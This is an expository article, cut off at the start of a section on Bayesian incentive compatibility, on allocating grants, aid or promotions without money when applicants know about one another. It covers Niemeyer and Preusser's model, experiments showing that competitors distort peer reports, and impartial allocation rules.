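# Allocation without money when applicants know about one another

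## The problem: a scarce good, applicants who know each other, and no payments

Peer information is what applicants for a scarce good know about one another's merits, such as which rival has the sounder proposal or which neighbour has really lost an income. Economists who work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people with private information, treat the use of this knowledge as a separate problem because the people who have it also want the good and may lie to get it. The problem is hardest when the allocator cannot use money to encourage honest reports.

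Suppose a foundation has a single grant of €100,000 for research on the reproduction of deep-sea corals, and all twelve groups in the world that work on the subject apply. The foundation's staff cannot judge the sampling plans, and most of the people who can are applicants. CoARA's *Distributed Peer-Review*, guidance from a coalition of research organisations, lists applicants' expertise in focused calls like this one among the reasons to let them do the reviewing. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) also describes recruiting enough outside reviewers as a persistent difficulty for funders. Some funders have therefore begun to have all the applicants to a call assess one another, as in the Volkswagen Foundation trial that Stafford, one of its evaluators, describes in *Distributed Peer Review*. However, applicants who review their rivals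 have a reason to mark them down, and many do.

Economists usually counter this kind of temptation with payments. In an auction, a bidder who exaggerates how much the good is worth risks paying too much for it. Payments can't do the same for a grant because, as *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2024) points out, the grant is itself money. If the foundation pays an applicant €10,000 for a candid report on a rival, it has given that applicant a tenth of the grant. If it charges the winner a fee, the winner has a smaller grant. Either way, the foundation is only dividing the same €100,000 differently. The paper, by economists at the California Institute of Technology and Bocconi University, is forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics* and is the central theoretical treatment of the problem.

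### Where else the problem arises

Aid is the best-studied case. Many governments in developing countries cannot observe household incomes, since most poor people work informally. A common substitute is the proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from assets a surveyor can see. The formula will miss a family that still has a large house but whose earner has fallen ill, though the neighbours will probably know. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared the formula with rankings by residents in 640 Indonesian villages. A randomly chosen third of the villages used the formula, another third held meetings at which residents ranked every household from richest to poorest, and the rest combined the two. Measured against a poverty line of two dollars a day, the meetings had an error rate about three percentage points higher than the formula.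 Yet villagers' rankings of one another still helped to predict consumption after controlling for every variable in the formula, so the neighbours had information that the formula missed.

Indonesia later used village meetings on a national scale. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2020 such meetings had allocated emergency cash to over 8 million of more than 37 million eligible households. Charging for the cash would defeat its purpose, because the household that can pay most is seldom the one that needs it.

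A similar problem arises in funding small businesses. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, ran a cash grant experiment among microentrepreneurs in India. The average marginal return to capital in their sample was 9.4 percent a month, but the estimate was between 24 and 30 percent for the third whom their community rated highest, a large gain from knowledge that no bank had. Payments are sometimes feasible, and the experiment also tested small payments for reports that matched the community's consensus. The theory of allocation without payments covers allocators who cannot do this or choose not to.

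A firm's head office divides an investment budget among divisions whose managers know a good deal about each other's projects, and charging a division for its share only moves money around within the firm. Niemeyer and Preusser cite the oil company BP, which reportedly used peer review to authorise capital spending across its business units. Goold (2005) studied the groups of managers that BP set up in *Making Peer Groups Effective*. Promotions pose the same problem when colleagues competing for the same post rate one another. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) uses data from a professional service firm in China with ratings of this kind. Olckers and Walsh (2022) survey the research in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* and add the examples of telescope time, jobs for freelancers, the award for the best footballer of the year and the papacy.

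### The model

Niemeyer and Preusser fit these cases into one model. The principal is whoever allocates the good, whether the foundation, the ministry or head office. The agents are the n ≥ 2 people or groups who want it. An agent gets a payoff of 1 from winning the good and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning. The principal gets u_i, a number between −1 and 1, from giving the good to agent i, and 0 from keeping it. A negative u_i means the applicant is so weak that the principal would rather give the good to nobody, which economists call withholding. For the coral foundation, this might mean carrying the money over to next year's call.

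The value u_i reflects the principal's view of merit, which the agents may not share. In the Indonesian experiment, the government cared about consumption, while villagers also weighed other factors and considered widowed households poorer than their spending implied. In the model, the villagers' ranking is informative but biased evidence about u_i.

Nobody observes the values at the outset. Each agent i has a type θ_i, which contains everything the agent privately knows about itself and the others. Peer information is the part of the type that bears on the merits of giving the good to somebody else. Each agent has finitely many possible types, and at least two. A probability distribution μ links the types of all the agents to the values u_1, ..., u_n. Types may correlate with one another and with anybody's value in any way, and an agent may or may not know its own value.

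The agents need not agree on μ, which can represent the principal's own estimate of who knows what about whom. This still assumes a well-informed principal. In almost every model that Olckers and Walsh surveyed, the designer has no prior information about the reports.

A mechanism is a rule that the principal fixes in advance and that turns the agents' reports into each agent's chance of getting the good. Formally, it is a function q that assigns to every profile of types θ = (θ_1, ..., θ_n) chances q_1(θ), ..., q_n(θ) that add up to at most 1. The principal withholds the good with the remaining probability. The same numbers can represent shares of a divisible budget, as long as the principal's payoff grows in proportion to the share. Real funders collect scores or nominations rather than types, but modeling reports as types loses no generality. By a standard result, the revelation principle,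 whatever a principal can achieve with some questionnaire and some way of counting the answers, it can also achieve by asking for types directly under a rule that makes honesty a best reply.

The principal's expected payoff from honest reports is then

U(q) = Σ_θ Σ_i μ(θ) · q_i(θ) · E[u_i | θ].

For each agent i and profile θ, the formula multiplies the probability of θ, agent i's chance of winning at θ, and the value the principal expects from agent i given everything the agents know. It then sums over agents and profiles. The principal chooses the q that maximizes this sum among the rules that give agents no reason to lie. Under the strictest reading of that condition, an agent's report can never change that agent's own chance of winning.

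### Four applicants in a line

Niemeyer and Preusser suggest a social network as one natural source of peer information: researchers know neighbouring subfields, villagers know the people next door, and divisions know others at their site. In a small example with invented numbers, four applicants stand in a line, 1–2–3–4. Each proposal is independently strong (u_i = 1) or weak (u_i = −1) with equal probability. Each applicant forms an impression of each neighbour's proposal, which is right with probability 0.8, but has no idea about its own.

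Applicant 2's type is then a pair of impressions, one of applicant 1 and one of applicant 3, so applicant 2 has four possible types. Applicant 1 has only two, since it sees only applicant 2. With honest reports the principal can work out what to expect from any proposal:

| What the neighbours report | Probability that the proposal is strong | Principal's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours, both "strong" | 0.94 | 0.88 |
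| One neighbour, "strong" | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two neighbours who disagree | 0.50 | 0 |
| One neighbour, "weak" | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Two neighbours, both "weak" | 0.06 | −0.88 |

A principal who asks nobody expects 0 from any choice. If the principal hears honest reports and gives the good to the applicant with the highest expected value, or withholds it when none is positive, the average value is about 0.69. With perfect knowledge of every proposal, it would be 0.94. With honest reports, the principal therefore gets nearly three quarters of the value of perfect knowledge, even though the reports are rather noisy.

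The types in this example are also correlated. Applicants 1 and 3 both have an impression of applicant 2, and because both impressions depend on the same proposal, they agree 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they were independent.

The reports are hard to trust because they come from competitors. Suppose that applicants 2 and 3 both have two favourable neighbours and that the principal tosses a coin between them. If applicant 3 falsely reports that applicant 2's proposal is weak, applicant 2's expected value drops to 0 and applicant 3's chance of winning rises from one half to 1.

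### What the usual assumption leaves out

Much of mechanism design assumes that agents each know only their own value and that these values are statistically independent. Under this assumption, the principal can't use reports to improve the allocation without payments. The other agents' reports carry no information about u_i, because their types are independent of it. Agent i's own report doesn't help either. Every type of agent i wants the good and has no way to show that it deserves it more, so every type would make whichever report gave the best chance of winning. For honesty to be a best reply, agent i must therefore expect the same chance of winning whatever it reports. That chance then can't rise with u_i, so agent i contributes to the principal's payoff only its average chance of winning times the average of u_i. The best the principal can do is give the good to whichever agent looked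 best beforehand, or keep it if they all looked bad.

The assumption has two parts, that applicants' types are independent and that each type concerns only its owner. Relaxing either one brings peer information back. If each farmer knows only the state of their own field, but fields on the same river flood together, one farmer's report of a ruined crop is evidence about the farm next door. Types can also be independent but concern other people, as when each of the twelve coral groups has read one other group's proposal and no two have read the same one. Their impressions are statistically independent, yet together they cover all twelve proposals. The model therefore lets types and values correlate in any way.

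### Four premises

The theory needs four further assumptions about the agents and about what the principal can do, and some fit the applications better than others.

Every agent always wants the good. How much they want it may vary with what they know, and Niemeyer and Preusser note that their analysis would not change as long as the payoff from winning never changes sign, so the "good" can even be a chore that everyone would like to avoid. The premise excludes an agent who wants to win in some circumstances and lose in others, such as a researcher who has just accepted a larger grant elsewhere on terms that forbid a second. A funder could safely let that researcher's own report decide whether they stay in the running. The premise seems mild for competitive grants and cash transfers.

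Agents are also assumed to care only about whether they themselves win. This is a much stronger assumption, since applicants may want to help their co-authors or cousins. Olckers and Walsh say that most models make it, although nepotism is common in the empirical studies they review. An agent whose report cannot affect its own chance of winning may still use it to help a friend. Recent work has begun to relax this assumption. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) studies allocation without payments when agents have information about some of their peers in a network and their payoffs can depend on what others receive.

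The third assumption is that agents tell the truth when they have nothing at stake in their reports. Once a rule has removed every way to improve one's own chance, an agent loses nothing by reporting honestly, carelessly or spitefully. Olckers and Walsh warn that this indifference allows many equilibria, some of them bad, and that some models deal with it by assuming that people prefer honesty when lying brings them nothing. The assumption is plausible for a quick judgement about a neighbour, but less so when an applicant would have to spend an evening reading eight long proposals to form an opinion and could stay silent instead.

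Finally, the principal cannot check a report against the facts, punish a liar afterwards or promise an honest loser better treatment next time. Niemeyer and Preusser exclude these tools to isolate what peer information can do on its own, and they acknowledge that the tools may matter in practice. A ministry can survey a sample of households, for example, and a university teacher can re-mark a few of the essays that students have graded for each other. A funder has less to check against, because the quality of a research proposal may not be clear for years, if ever.

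## Evidence that people misjudge rivals when a prize is at stake

Special rules for peer assessment are worth having only if people distort their reports when they compete. Niemeyer and Preusser cite four studies as evidence that they do: two laboratory experiments, a study of a Chinese firm's personnel records, and a field experiment with small businesses in India. To detect a dishonest judgement, the researchers needed an estimate of the honest one. One study got it from a postal worker, another from 620 strangers on the internet, another from colleagues of a different rank, and the last from neighbours who believed that nothing depended on their answers.

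### Envelopes, drawings and promotions

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2010, 160 students spent half an hour preparing letters in groups of eight. Each student filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put it in a box. Then everyone counted the envelopes in the other boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box between 0 and 1. A supervisor did the same. Later a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the outcome, counted and rated everything again.

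Some students earned a piece rate of one dollar per envelope, multiplied by its quality. Others earned the same rate and competed for a $25 bonus for the best producer in the room. In one version, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the other, both pay and the bonus depended on the average of the supervisor's and the seven peers' assessments, so a student could improve the odds of winning by marking the others down.

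| Payment | Envelopes per student | Letter carrier's count, adjusted for quality | Peers' count, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, peers help to decide | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Students paid a piece rate assessed one another, if anything, more generously than the letter carrier did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When their assessments helped decide the bonus, students credited one another with 21 percent less than the letter carrier did.

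The theory assumes that people report honestly when they have nothing to gain by lying. The students in the middle row had nothing to gain, but they still marked their rivals down by about one envelope. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this is an emotional response to competition, and estimate that it accounts for 47 percent of the marking down in the last row. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the last row itself (p = 0.09, against p < 0.01). If the effect is real, a rule that removes the incentive to lie will still leave some of the hostility.

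Most of the lying was restrained. A student who wanted the bonus did best by reporting zero envelopes for all seven rivals, yet only nine of some 280 counts were zero. Students mainly undercounted people who had produced more than they had, so that a lead of four envelopes shrank to about three. They lied much more freely about quality. Even for a rival with the same output, they rated quality nearly 0.2 points below the letter carrier's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a count, a quality rating mostly has no right answer that others can check, which is bad news for grant review, where almost everything is a judgement of quality.

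Expecting unfair marking also seems to have reduced effort. Students whose peers helped to decide the bonus made about 2.5 fewer envelopes than students judged only by the supervisor. Only 60 percent of the peer-judged students expected their peers to report their output correctly, compared with 88 percent across the whole experiment, and this difference in expectations statistically accounts for their lower quality-adjusted output. But students reported their expectations after the work was done, so some who had done badly may have been blaming the others.

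*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports an experiment in which 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round, a participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. High-scoring pictures were displayed and earned money for the people who drew them. In one condition every displayed picture earned a fixed sum, while in the other the successful participants shared the reward.

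A reviewer who had submitted to the same exhibition as the author was a direct competitor. In *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation, Balietti describes reviewers who knowingly lowered a competitor's score to gain an advantage. Reviewers also agreed with one another less under competition. Judged against the independent ratings of 620 outside raters, they rejected many more good pictures with competition than without it. But competition also made the pictures more varied and more innovative. The problems with reviewing came from having the same people create and judge.

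Outside the laboratory, *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* covers 7,778 ratings that 153 employees of the Chinese firm gave one another between 2010 and 2014. Employees anonymously rated everyone else in their department from 0 to 10. To be promoted, they had to be rated in the top half of their level within the department and meet objective requirements such as tenure and project experience. Only colleagues at the same level were therefore rivals.

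Colleagues of other ranks rated qualified employees, meaning those who met the objective requirements, 0.17 points higher than unqualified ones. Colleagues of the same rank rated qualified employees 0.33 points lower than unqualified ones. Same-rank colleagues rated qualified employees only 0.06 points lower than other colleagues did, but rated unqualified employees 0.44 points higher. Most of the distortion therefore came from generosity towards people who were not yet a threat, rather than from marking down qualified ones. That generosity still hurts qualified employees under a rule based on relative position, and the researchers suggest that it may also disguise the marking down.

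The firm did not assign ranks or qualifications at random, so other explanations are possible. For instance, people at the same level may be kinder to colleagues who are struggling. The distortion in the final ratings was also small, because the average rating from colleagues of other ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall average.

### How much neighbours know

Lying matters only if people have useful information to report. The Indonesian villagers did, since their rankings added information that the asset formula missed. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* measured neighbours' knowledge in more detail, in an experiment in Amravati, an Indian city of about 550,000 people. The researchers put 1,345 owners of very small businesses into 274 groups of about five near neighbours. Group members knew each other well, and on average they reported visiting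 another member 22 times in the previous month.

The researchers asked neighbours to rank one another on income, profits, assets and other traits, and compared the rankings with what each person had said in an earlier survey. People whose average ranking was ten percentiles higher had incomes 1.8 percentiles higher, profits 2.0 higher and assets 2.2 higher. The rankings predicted scores on a memory test about as well, but did not measurably predict hours worked. These figures are modest, and a household's position in the income distribution predicted its assets better than its neighbours' combined opinion did. The figures for income and profits may also be slightly too high, because people who boast to a surveyor may boast to their neighbours as well.

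Neighbours were better at predicting who would gain most from a grant, which is what a funder would most want to know. Each person placed the others in one of five bands according to how much extra profit they expected each to make from $100. The researchers then gave $100 grants to a random third of the entrepreneurs and compared winners and losers with the same ranking. Each additional point in the average ranking was associated with a monthly return 10 to 21 percentage points higher. The top third earned the 24 to 30 percent a month mentioned earlier, while the researchers could not distinguish the bottom third's return from zero.

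The rankings became more valuable with each additional neighbour's opinion, up to the four that most groups could supply. But the people whom a majority named as the best judges were no more accurate than the rest (*Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021).

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, later reproduced Hussam and colleagues' main results but found a coding error that had exaggerated the neighbours' advantage over ordinary survey data. In the correction that Hussam and colleagues added to their appendix, the monthly return, measured by profits, for entrepreneurs placed in the top third was 25.8 percent using survey data alone, 24.2 percent using neighbours' rankings alone, and 37.8 percent using both. *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*,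 a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, still gives the older figures of 13.6 percent for survey data and 38 percent for both. So, as in Indonesia, neighbours' knowledge usefully supplements a good survey but is a poor substitute for it. Masetto and Ubfal also found that the rankings separated strong from middling prospects more clearly among men than among women.

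### What changed when grants depended on the rankings

The researchers told half the groups that whoever came first in each ranking would receive extra tickets in the lottery for the grants, without saying how many. The winner received one ticket per ranking, for at most four rankings, on top of the twenty that everyone had. In a group of five with one grant, winning all four would have raised a person's chance from 20 to 23 percent.

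Even so, the rankings became less accurate. A ten-percentile rise in a person's average ranking corresponded to a rise of 2.4 percentiles in their true position when nothing was at stake, but only about 1.7 when a prize was. That is a loss of 30 percent, or 34 percent for individual rankings before averaging. These figures cover rankings of income, profits and assets. Everyone ranked expected returns before hearing about the extra tickets, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy would have fallen for those rankings, which are the most valuable.

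The researchers tried two remedies. Some groups had to show one another their rankings after each question. Some received payments under the robust Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that asks people for their own judgement and a prediction of what others will report. It pays more for judgements that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and for accurate predictions. Honesty pays best if everyone else is honest, and nobody has to check the answers against the facts. The surveyors did not explain the formula, but told participants that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage.

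The table gives results for all eight combinations, calculated from the published estimates. Each entry shows how many percentiles a person's true position rose with a ten-percentile rise in their neighbours' ranking of them.

| Reporting and payment | Nothing at stake | Grant at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Private, unpaid | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Public, unpaid | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Private, paid | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Public, paid | 2.1 | 1.6 |

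When a grant was at stake, payments more than doubled the accuracy of private rankings. Public reporting made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that people face opposing pressures when others are listening, because relatives expect support and everyone else expects honesty.

The table also shows that the overall loss of accuracy comes mostly from groups that reported in public without payment. In the private, unpaid groups, which are closest to an ordinary confidential reference, the fall from 1.5 to 1.2 is well within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that stakes made rankings less accurate on average, but it doesn't show precisely how much less accurate they make a confidential report. The estimates for payments are also imprecise. Averaged over public and private groups, payments raised accuracy under stakes from 1.3 to 2.2, close to the 2.4 of unpaid groups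 with nothing at stake, but this gain narrowly misses statistical significance. Payments did not make people's reports about themselves more accurate.

### Lowering rivals or raising relatives

People in Amravati favoured their relatives. In private and without payment, they placed a family member about 0.4 of a rank higher than other neighbours on a scale of five. Hussam and colleagues estimated this bonus at 0.47 of a rank when nothing was at stake and 0.32 when a grant was. For close friends, the estimates were 0.34 and 0.06. The researchers' summary suggests that people were trying to win the grant for their families, but these estimates fit that explanation less well, because people favoured relatives and friends even with no grant at stake. The favouritism may partly have been a sincere high opinion of people they liked. Masetto and Ubfal found favouritism towards relatives mainly among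 men, although women also ranked close friends higher.

If stakes did not increase favouritism, something else must have made the rankings less accurate. Participants may have ranked their rivals for the extra tickets too low. The tickets went to whoever the group ranked highest on income, profits or assets, so participants may also have ranked poorer neighbours too high out of kindness, because they thought those neighbours needed the money more. The researchers acknowledge this second possibility and cannot fully separate it from self-interest.

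The students with the envelopes had fewer ties, since a typical participant knew only one or two of the others in the room, and their distortion was nearly all downward. In the Chinese firm, where colleagues worked together for years, people rated those who posed no threat more generously and strong rivals less favourably. How people lie thus seems to depend on their ties to those they judge. The sizes of the distortions are harder to compare, because the 21 percent undercount of rivals' work measures bias, while the 30 percent loss in Amravati measures how much less informative the rankings became.

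## Rules under which a report cannot help the person who makes it

The students who competed for the $25 bonus never scored their own envelopes, but each could still gain by marking down everyone else's. Barring applicants from judging themselves is therefore not enough to keep them honest. The principal also needs a rule under which an applicant's report about the others does not affect that applicant's own chance of winning.

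### The condition on the rule

In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other players do. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if honest reporting is dominant for every agent. Let θ_-i stand for the reports of everybody except agent i, and suppose that agent i could have either of two types, θ_i or θ_i′. Neither type gains by posing as the other only if

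q_i(θ_i, θ_-i) ≥ q_i(θ_i′, θ_-i) and

q_i(θ_i′, θ_-i) ≥ q_i(θ_i, θ_-i).

Both inequalities can hold only if the two chances are equal. The same is true for every pair of types, so agent i's chance does not change with its own report and depends only on θ_-i. Niemeyer and Preusser (2023) show in *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*, an earlier working paper, that how strongly an agent wants the good does not matter, because it multiplies both sides of each inequality by the same positive number.

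In the line of four applicants, applicant 3 raised its chance from one half to 1 by reporting unfavorably on applicant 2. Under a dominant-strategy rule, applicant 3 has the same chance whichever report it makes. Its report can still affect how the principal divides the remaining probability among applicants 1, 2 and 4.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call an award rule impartial if a person's message never influences whether that person wins. They trace the idea to a 2008 paper by de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, in which business partners divide a bonus and each partner's report on what the others contributed must not affect that partner's own share. Moulin's *Impartial Peer Evaluation* generalises the definition by requiring that an agent's message not influence the aspects of the decision that matter to that agent. For agents who care only about winning,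 impartiality is equivalent to dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, study how much better an impartial rule can do if it starts from a forecast of who will be nominated most.

Keeping reviews confidential does not make a rule impartial. Moulin points out that even when nobody can learn who wrote which review, Smith may still consider how a review of Jones will affect Smith's own standing.

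The main attraction of impartial rules is that an applicant can't gain by lying, whatever they believe about the others. The applicant doesn't have to guess what the others will report, whether they will be honest or what the principal thinks of them, and wouldn't gain by lying even after reading all the other reports. Many students in the envelope experiment expected unfair counts from their peers. Under an impartial rule, unfair peers could still keep a student from winning the prize, but the student couldn't improve their own chances by being unfair in return. The principal's mistakes don't give applicants a reason to lie either, though a foundation that overestimates how well the coral groups know one another may still fund the wrong group.

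When two applicants know the same proposal, their reports should usually agree, so a principal could detect likely lies by comparing reports and lower the chances of an applicant whose report looks implausible beside the others. The principal cannot do this under an impartial rule, but can under a rule that meets only the weaker requirement of Bayesian incentive compatibility. Every strategy is dominant under an impartial rule, as Holzman and Moulin observe, so applicants have no incentive to put effort into their reports.

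### Peer value

Since agent i's own report cannot affect its chance, the principal has only the other agents' reports to go on when setting it. The principal's expected value of giving the good to agent i, judged from those reports alone, is the agent's peer value:

ū_i(θ_-i) = E[u_i | θ_-i].

The principal's payoff depends on the agents' information only through these peer values. The payoff formula given earlier adds up μ(θ) · q_i(θ) · E[u_i | θ] over all agents and all sets of reports. Under an impartial rule, q_i is the same for every type that agent i might have, as long as the others' reports stay fixed. The principal can therefore average E[u_i | θ] over agent i's possible types before multiplying by q_i, and that average is ū_i(θ_-i). This gives

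U(q) = E[ Σ_i q_i(θ_-i) · ū_i(θ_-i) ].

An agent's peer value leaves out what the agent knows about its own merit. Suppose that each of the four applicants in the line also knows for certain whether its own proposal is strong. If they were sure to be honest, the principal could fund a strong proposal whenever there was one, for an average value of 0.94. But if applicant 2 has a poor impression of applicant 1's proposal, applicant 1's peer value is still −0.60 even when applicant 1 knows that the proposal is strong, because its own report can't count toward that value.

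An impartial rule cannot reward agents for self-praise or for any other evidence of merit in their reports. A researcher who writes a perceptive review of a rival's sampling plan is probably a good scientist, but the rule cannot reward the reviewer for it. What agents know about themselves can only help to decide other agents' chances. For example, a farmer's report of a ruined crop can strengthen the neighbouring farm's claim, but not the farmer's own.

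If the other agents know nothing that bears on u_i, agent i's peer value is E[u_i] whatever they report. When no agent has peer information about any other, the principal's payoff is the sum over agents of each one's average chance times its average value. The best rule then ignores the reports, as it does when agents know only their own, statistically independent values.

Peer values also limit what any impartial rule can achieve. For each set of reports, the applicants' chances add up to at most 1, so the sum of peer values weighted by those chances can't exceed the highest peer value, or 0 if they are all negative. Niemeyer and Preusser therefore note that no impartial rule beats always choosing the applicant with the highest peer value. In the line of four, the limit is 0.69, whether or not the applicants know the quality of their own proposals.

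The rule that would reach the ceiling usually isn't impartial. Applicant 3 cannot change its own peer value, but it can move up the ranking by lowering applicant 2's, which is how its lie worked.

### Choosing an agent or using its information

If an impartial rule gives the good to agent i for certain at some set of reports, it must still do so whatever agent i reports, as long as the other reports stay the same. Since nobody else can win in those cases, agent i's information is of no use. More generally, if agent i wins with probability p, its report can affect only what happens with the remaining probability 1 − p. Niemeyer and Preusser describe this as a trade-off between allocating to an agent and using what the agent knows about its peers.

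The line of four shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose applicant 2 calls applicant 1 strong and applicant 3 weak, applicant 3 calls applicant 2 strong and applicant 4 weak, and applicant 4 calls applicant 3 weak. Applicants 3 and 4 now look bad whatever applicant 1 says about applicant 2, which the principal has yet to hear.

| Applicant 1's report on applicant 2 | Probability | Peer value of applicant 1 | Peer value of applicant 2 |
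|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| "Weak" | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0 |

If applicant 1 were certain to report honestly, the principal would fund applicant 2 after a favourable report and applicant 1 after an unfavourable one. The average value would be 0.68 × 0.88 + 0.32 × 0.60, or about 0.79. But under that rule applicant 1 is funded only after an unfavourable report, so applicant 1 will always give one.

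An impartial rule must give applicant 1 the same chance of funding in both rows. If the principal always funds applicant 1, the value is 0.60 and the report goes unused. If the principal never funds applicant 1, it can use the report to decide whether to fund applicant 2, which is worth 0.68 × 0.88, or about 0.60. Any fixed lottery between the two options also gives about 0.60. The principal therefore loses about a quarter of the value that honest reports would bring, even before considering the other three applicants' incentives.

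The two options tie because every applicant in the example judges equally well. If applicant 1's impressions were right nine times in ten and the others' were still right eight times in ten, using applicant 1 only as a source of information would be worth 0.70, compared with 0.60 for funding it. The choice is harder when the best judges are also the strongest applicants, as they may well be in a small research field.

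### Two agents, and what a third and fourth add

The trade-off is at its most severe when there are only two agents and the principal has to give the good to one of them. Impartiality makes agent 1's chance a function of θ_2 alone and agent 2's chance a function of θ_1 alone, and the two must always add up to 1:

q_1(θ_2) + q_2(θ_1) = 1.

If θ_2 changes while θ_1 stays fixed, q_2 stays the same, so q_1 must too. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that q_2 is also constant. The principal can name the winner in advance or toss a coin with fixed odds, but cannot use either report. With two rivals, whatever one loses the other gains, so any report that affects a rival also affects the person who makes it.

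A funder that may keep the money can do better. Suppose the line has only two applicants, each judging the other's proposal as accurately as before. If the funder must give the grant to one of them, every impartial rule is worth 0 on average. If it may keep the money, it can give each applicant a one-half chance whenever the other calls its proposal strong. This is feasible because the two chances never add up to more than 1. The rule is worth 0.30 on average, the most any impartial rule can achieve here. Always picking the higher peer value when it is positive would reach the ceiling of 0.45. The funder falls short because, when only one proposal gets a favourable report, the money stays unspent half the time.

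The funder could earn the same 0.30 by asking only applicant 2 about applicant 1 and never considering applicant 2 for the grant. Holzman and Moulin show that with three agents and a good that must be given away, any impartial rule without lotteries either always picks the same winner or lets one agent choose between the other two.

Once there are four agents, everyone can have both a chance of winning and some influence on the outcome. Holzman and Moulin give an example adapted from work by Kato and Ohseto. Each of four agents, A, B, C and D, answers yes or no, and the table below determines the winner.

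| Who says yes among A, B and C | Winner if D says no | Winner if D says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or all three | D | D |
| Only A | C | B |
| Only B | A | C |
| Only C | B | A |
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
| C and A | C | A |

When D says no, A wins if B alone says yes and also if A and B both do, so A's answer doesn't affect whether A wins. The same check works for the other agents. But the answers have no natural meaning, and nobody could use this table to find the best candidate. The example proves only that, once there are four agents, impartiality doesn't force the principal to exclude anyone as a possible winner or as a source of information.

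### Treating every report alike

Funders often collect the same form from every reviewer and average the answers, regardless of who gave them. In their 2023 working paper, Niemeyer and Preusser say such a rule is desirable because it protects the privacy of people who judge their peers, is simple, and gives everyone the same voting rights. They then prove that such a rule is useless if the principal must also be impartial and must give the good to one of the agents.

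Anonymity here requires that all agents choose from the same set of possible reports and that, for any three different agents i, j and k, agent k's chance of winning stays the same if i and j swap reports. The definition allows the rule to favour some agents from the start, and it does not restrict how the swap affects the chances of i and j themselves. If the good always goes to one of the agents, every impartial mechanism that is anonymous in this sense ignores all reports, even if the principal uses lotteries.

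The proof can be shortened to two steps. First, let agent i report x and agent j report y, and then let them swap reports. By anonymity, nobody else's chance changes, and since all chances add up to 1, the sum of i's and j's chances stays the same too. The swap changes the report i faces from y to x and the report j faces from x to y. So if facing y instead of x would raise i's chance by d, it must raise j's chance by d too, given the same reports from the remaining agents. A change in one person's report therefore has the same effect on the chance of every other agent who faces the same remaining reports.

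Suppose that all agents but one report z, and the other switches from x to y. By impartiality, the switch doesn't change that agent's own chance. The chances of the n − 1 others all change by the same amount d, and since the total must stay at 1, d is 0. Now suppose that one of the others reports w instead of z. This agent's chance doesn't depend on its own report, so the switch from x to y still doesn't affect it. The chances of the remaining n − 2 again change by the same amount, which must be 0. Repeating this step with one more differing report each time covers every possible set of reports.

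This result has a consequence for environments in which the agents are fully symmetric, meaning that the joint distribution of types and values stays the same when agents exchange places. In such environments, an agent's type, taken alone, is equally informative about each of its rivals. Farms of the same size along one stretch of river might be an example. If one farmer reports a flooded field, the ministry should raise its estimate of the damage on every other farm by the same amount.

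In such an environment, no impartial rule that must give the good away does better than a rule that ignores the reports. Shuffling the agents' names at random before applying an impartial rule doesn't change its expected payoff, because the environment is the same under any assignment of names. The shuffled rule is also impartial and anonymous, so by the previous result it is constant, meaning that it ignores the reports. A ministry with one relief payment to give could therefore do just as well by choosing a farm by lot.

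Both results hold only if the good must be given away. If the ministry may withhold the payment, it can draw one farm by lot, ask all the others about flooding and pay only if enough of them report it. The others' reports count equally, and no farmer's report affects their own chance of being paid. In the line of four applicants, a funder using this method would get 0.30 on average, compared with 0 under an anonymous impartial rule that had to give the grant away and a ceiling of 0.69.

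A principal who must give the good away can avoid the anonymity result by changing what agents can report. Suppose each agent nominates another agent for a prize, and the principal draws one agent at random and gives the prize to that agent's nominee. Niemeyer and Preusser's definition no longer applies because the agents choose from different sets of reports, since A can nominate B but not A. Each agent's chance of winning is the number of nominations it receives divided by n, whoever sent them, and no agent can add to its own count. If agents could nominate themselves, each could raise its own chance by 1/n.

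The lottery is essential here. Holzman and Moulin prove that if an impartial rule uses no lottery and depends only on how many nominations each agent receives, it always picks the same winner. Intuitively, if a ballot can't affect whether its author wins, and the principal must treat all ballots alike, then it can't affect whether anybody else wins either. Holzman and Moulin also find that impartiality conflicts with other reasonable requirements for nomination rules.

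## What correlated information allows when honesty rests on beliefs

Bayesian incentive compatibility, which lets a principal penalise an applicant whose report clashes with the others', requires only that honesty be a best reply given what an agent believes about the others, if they are honest too:

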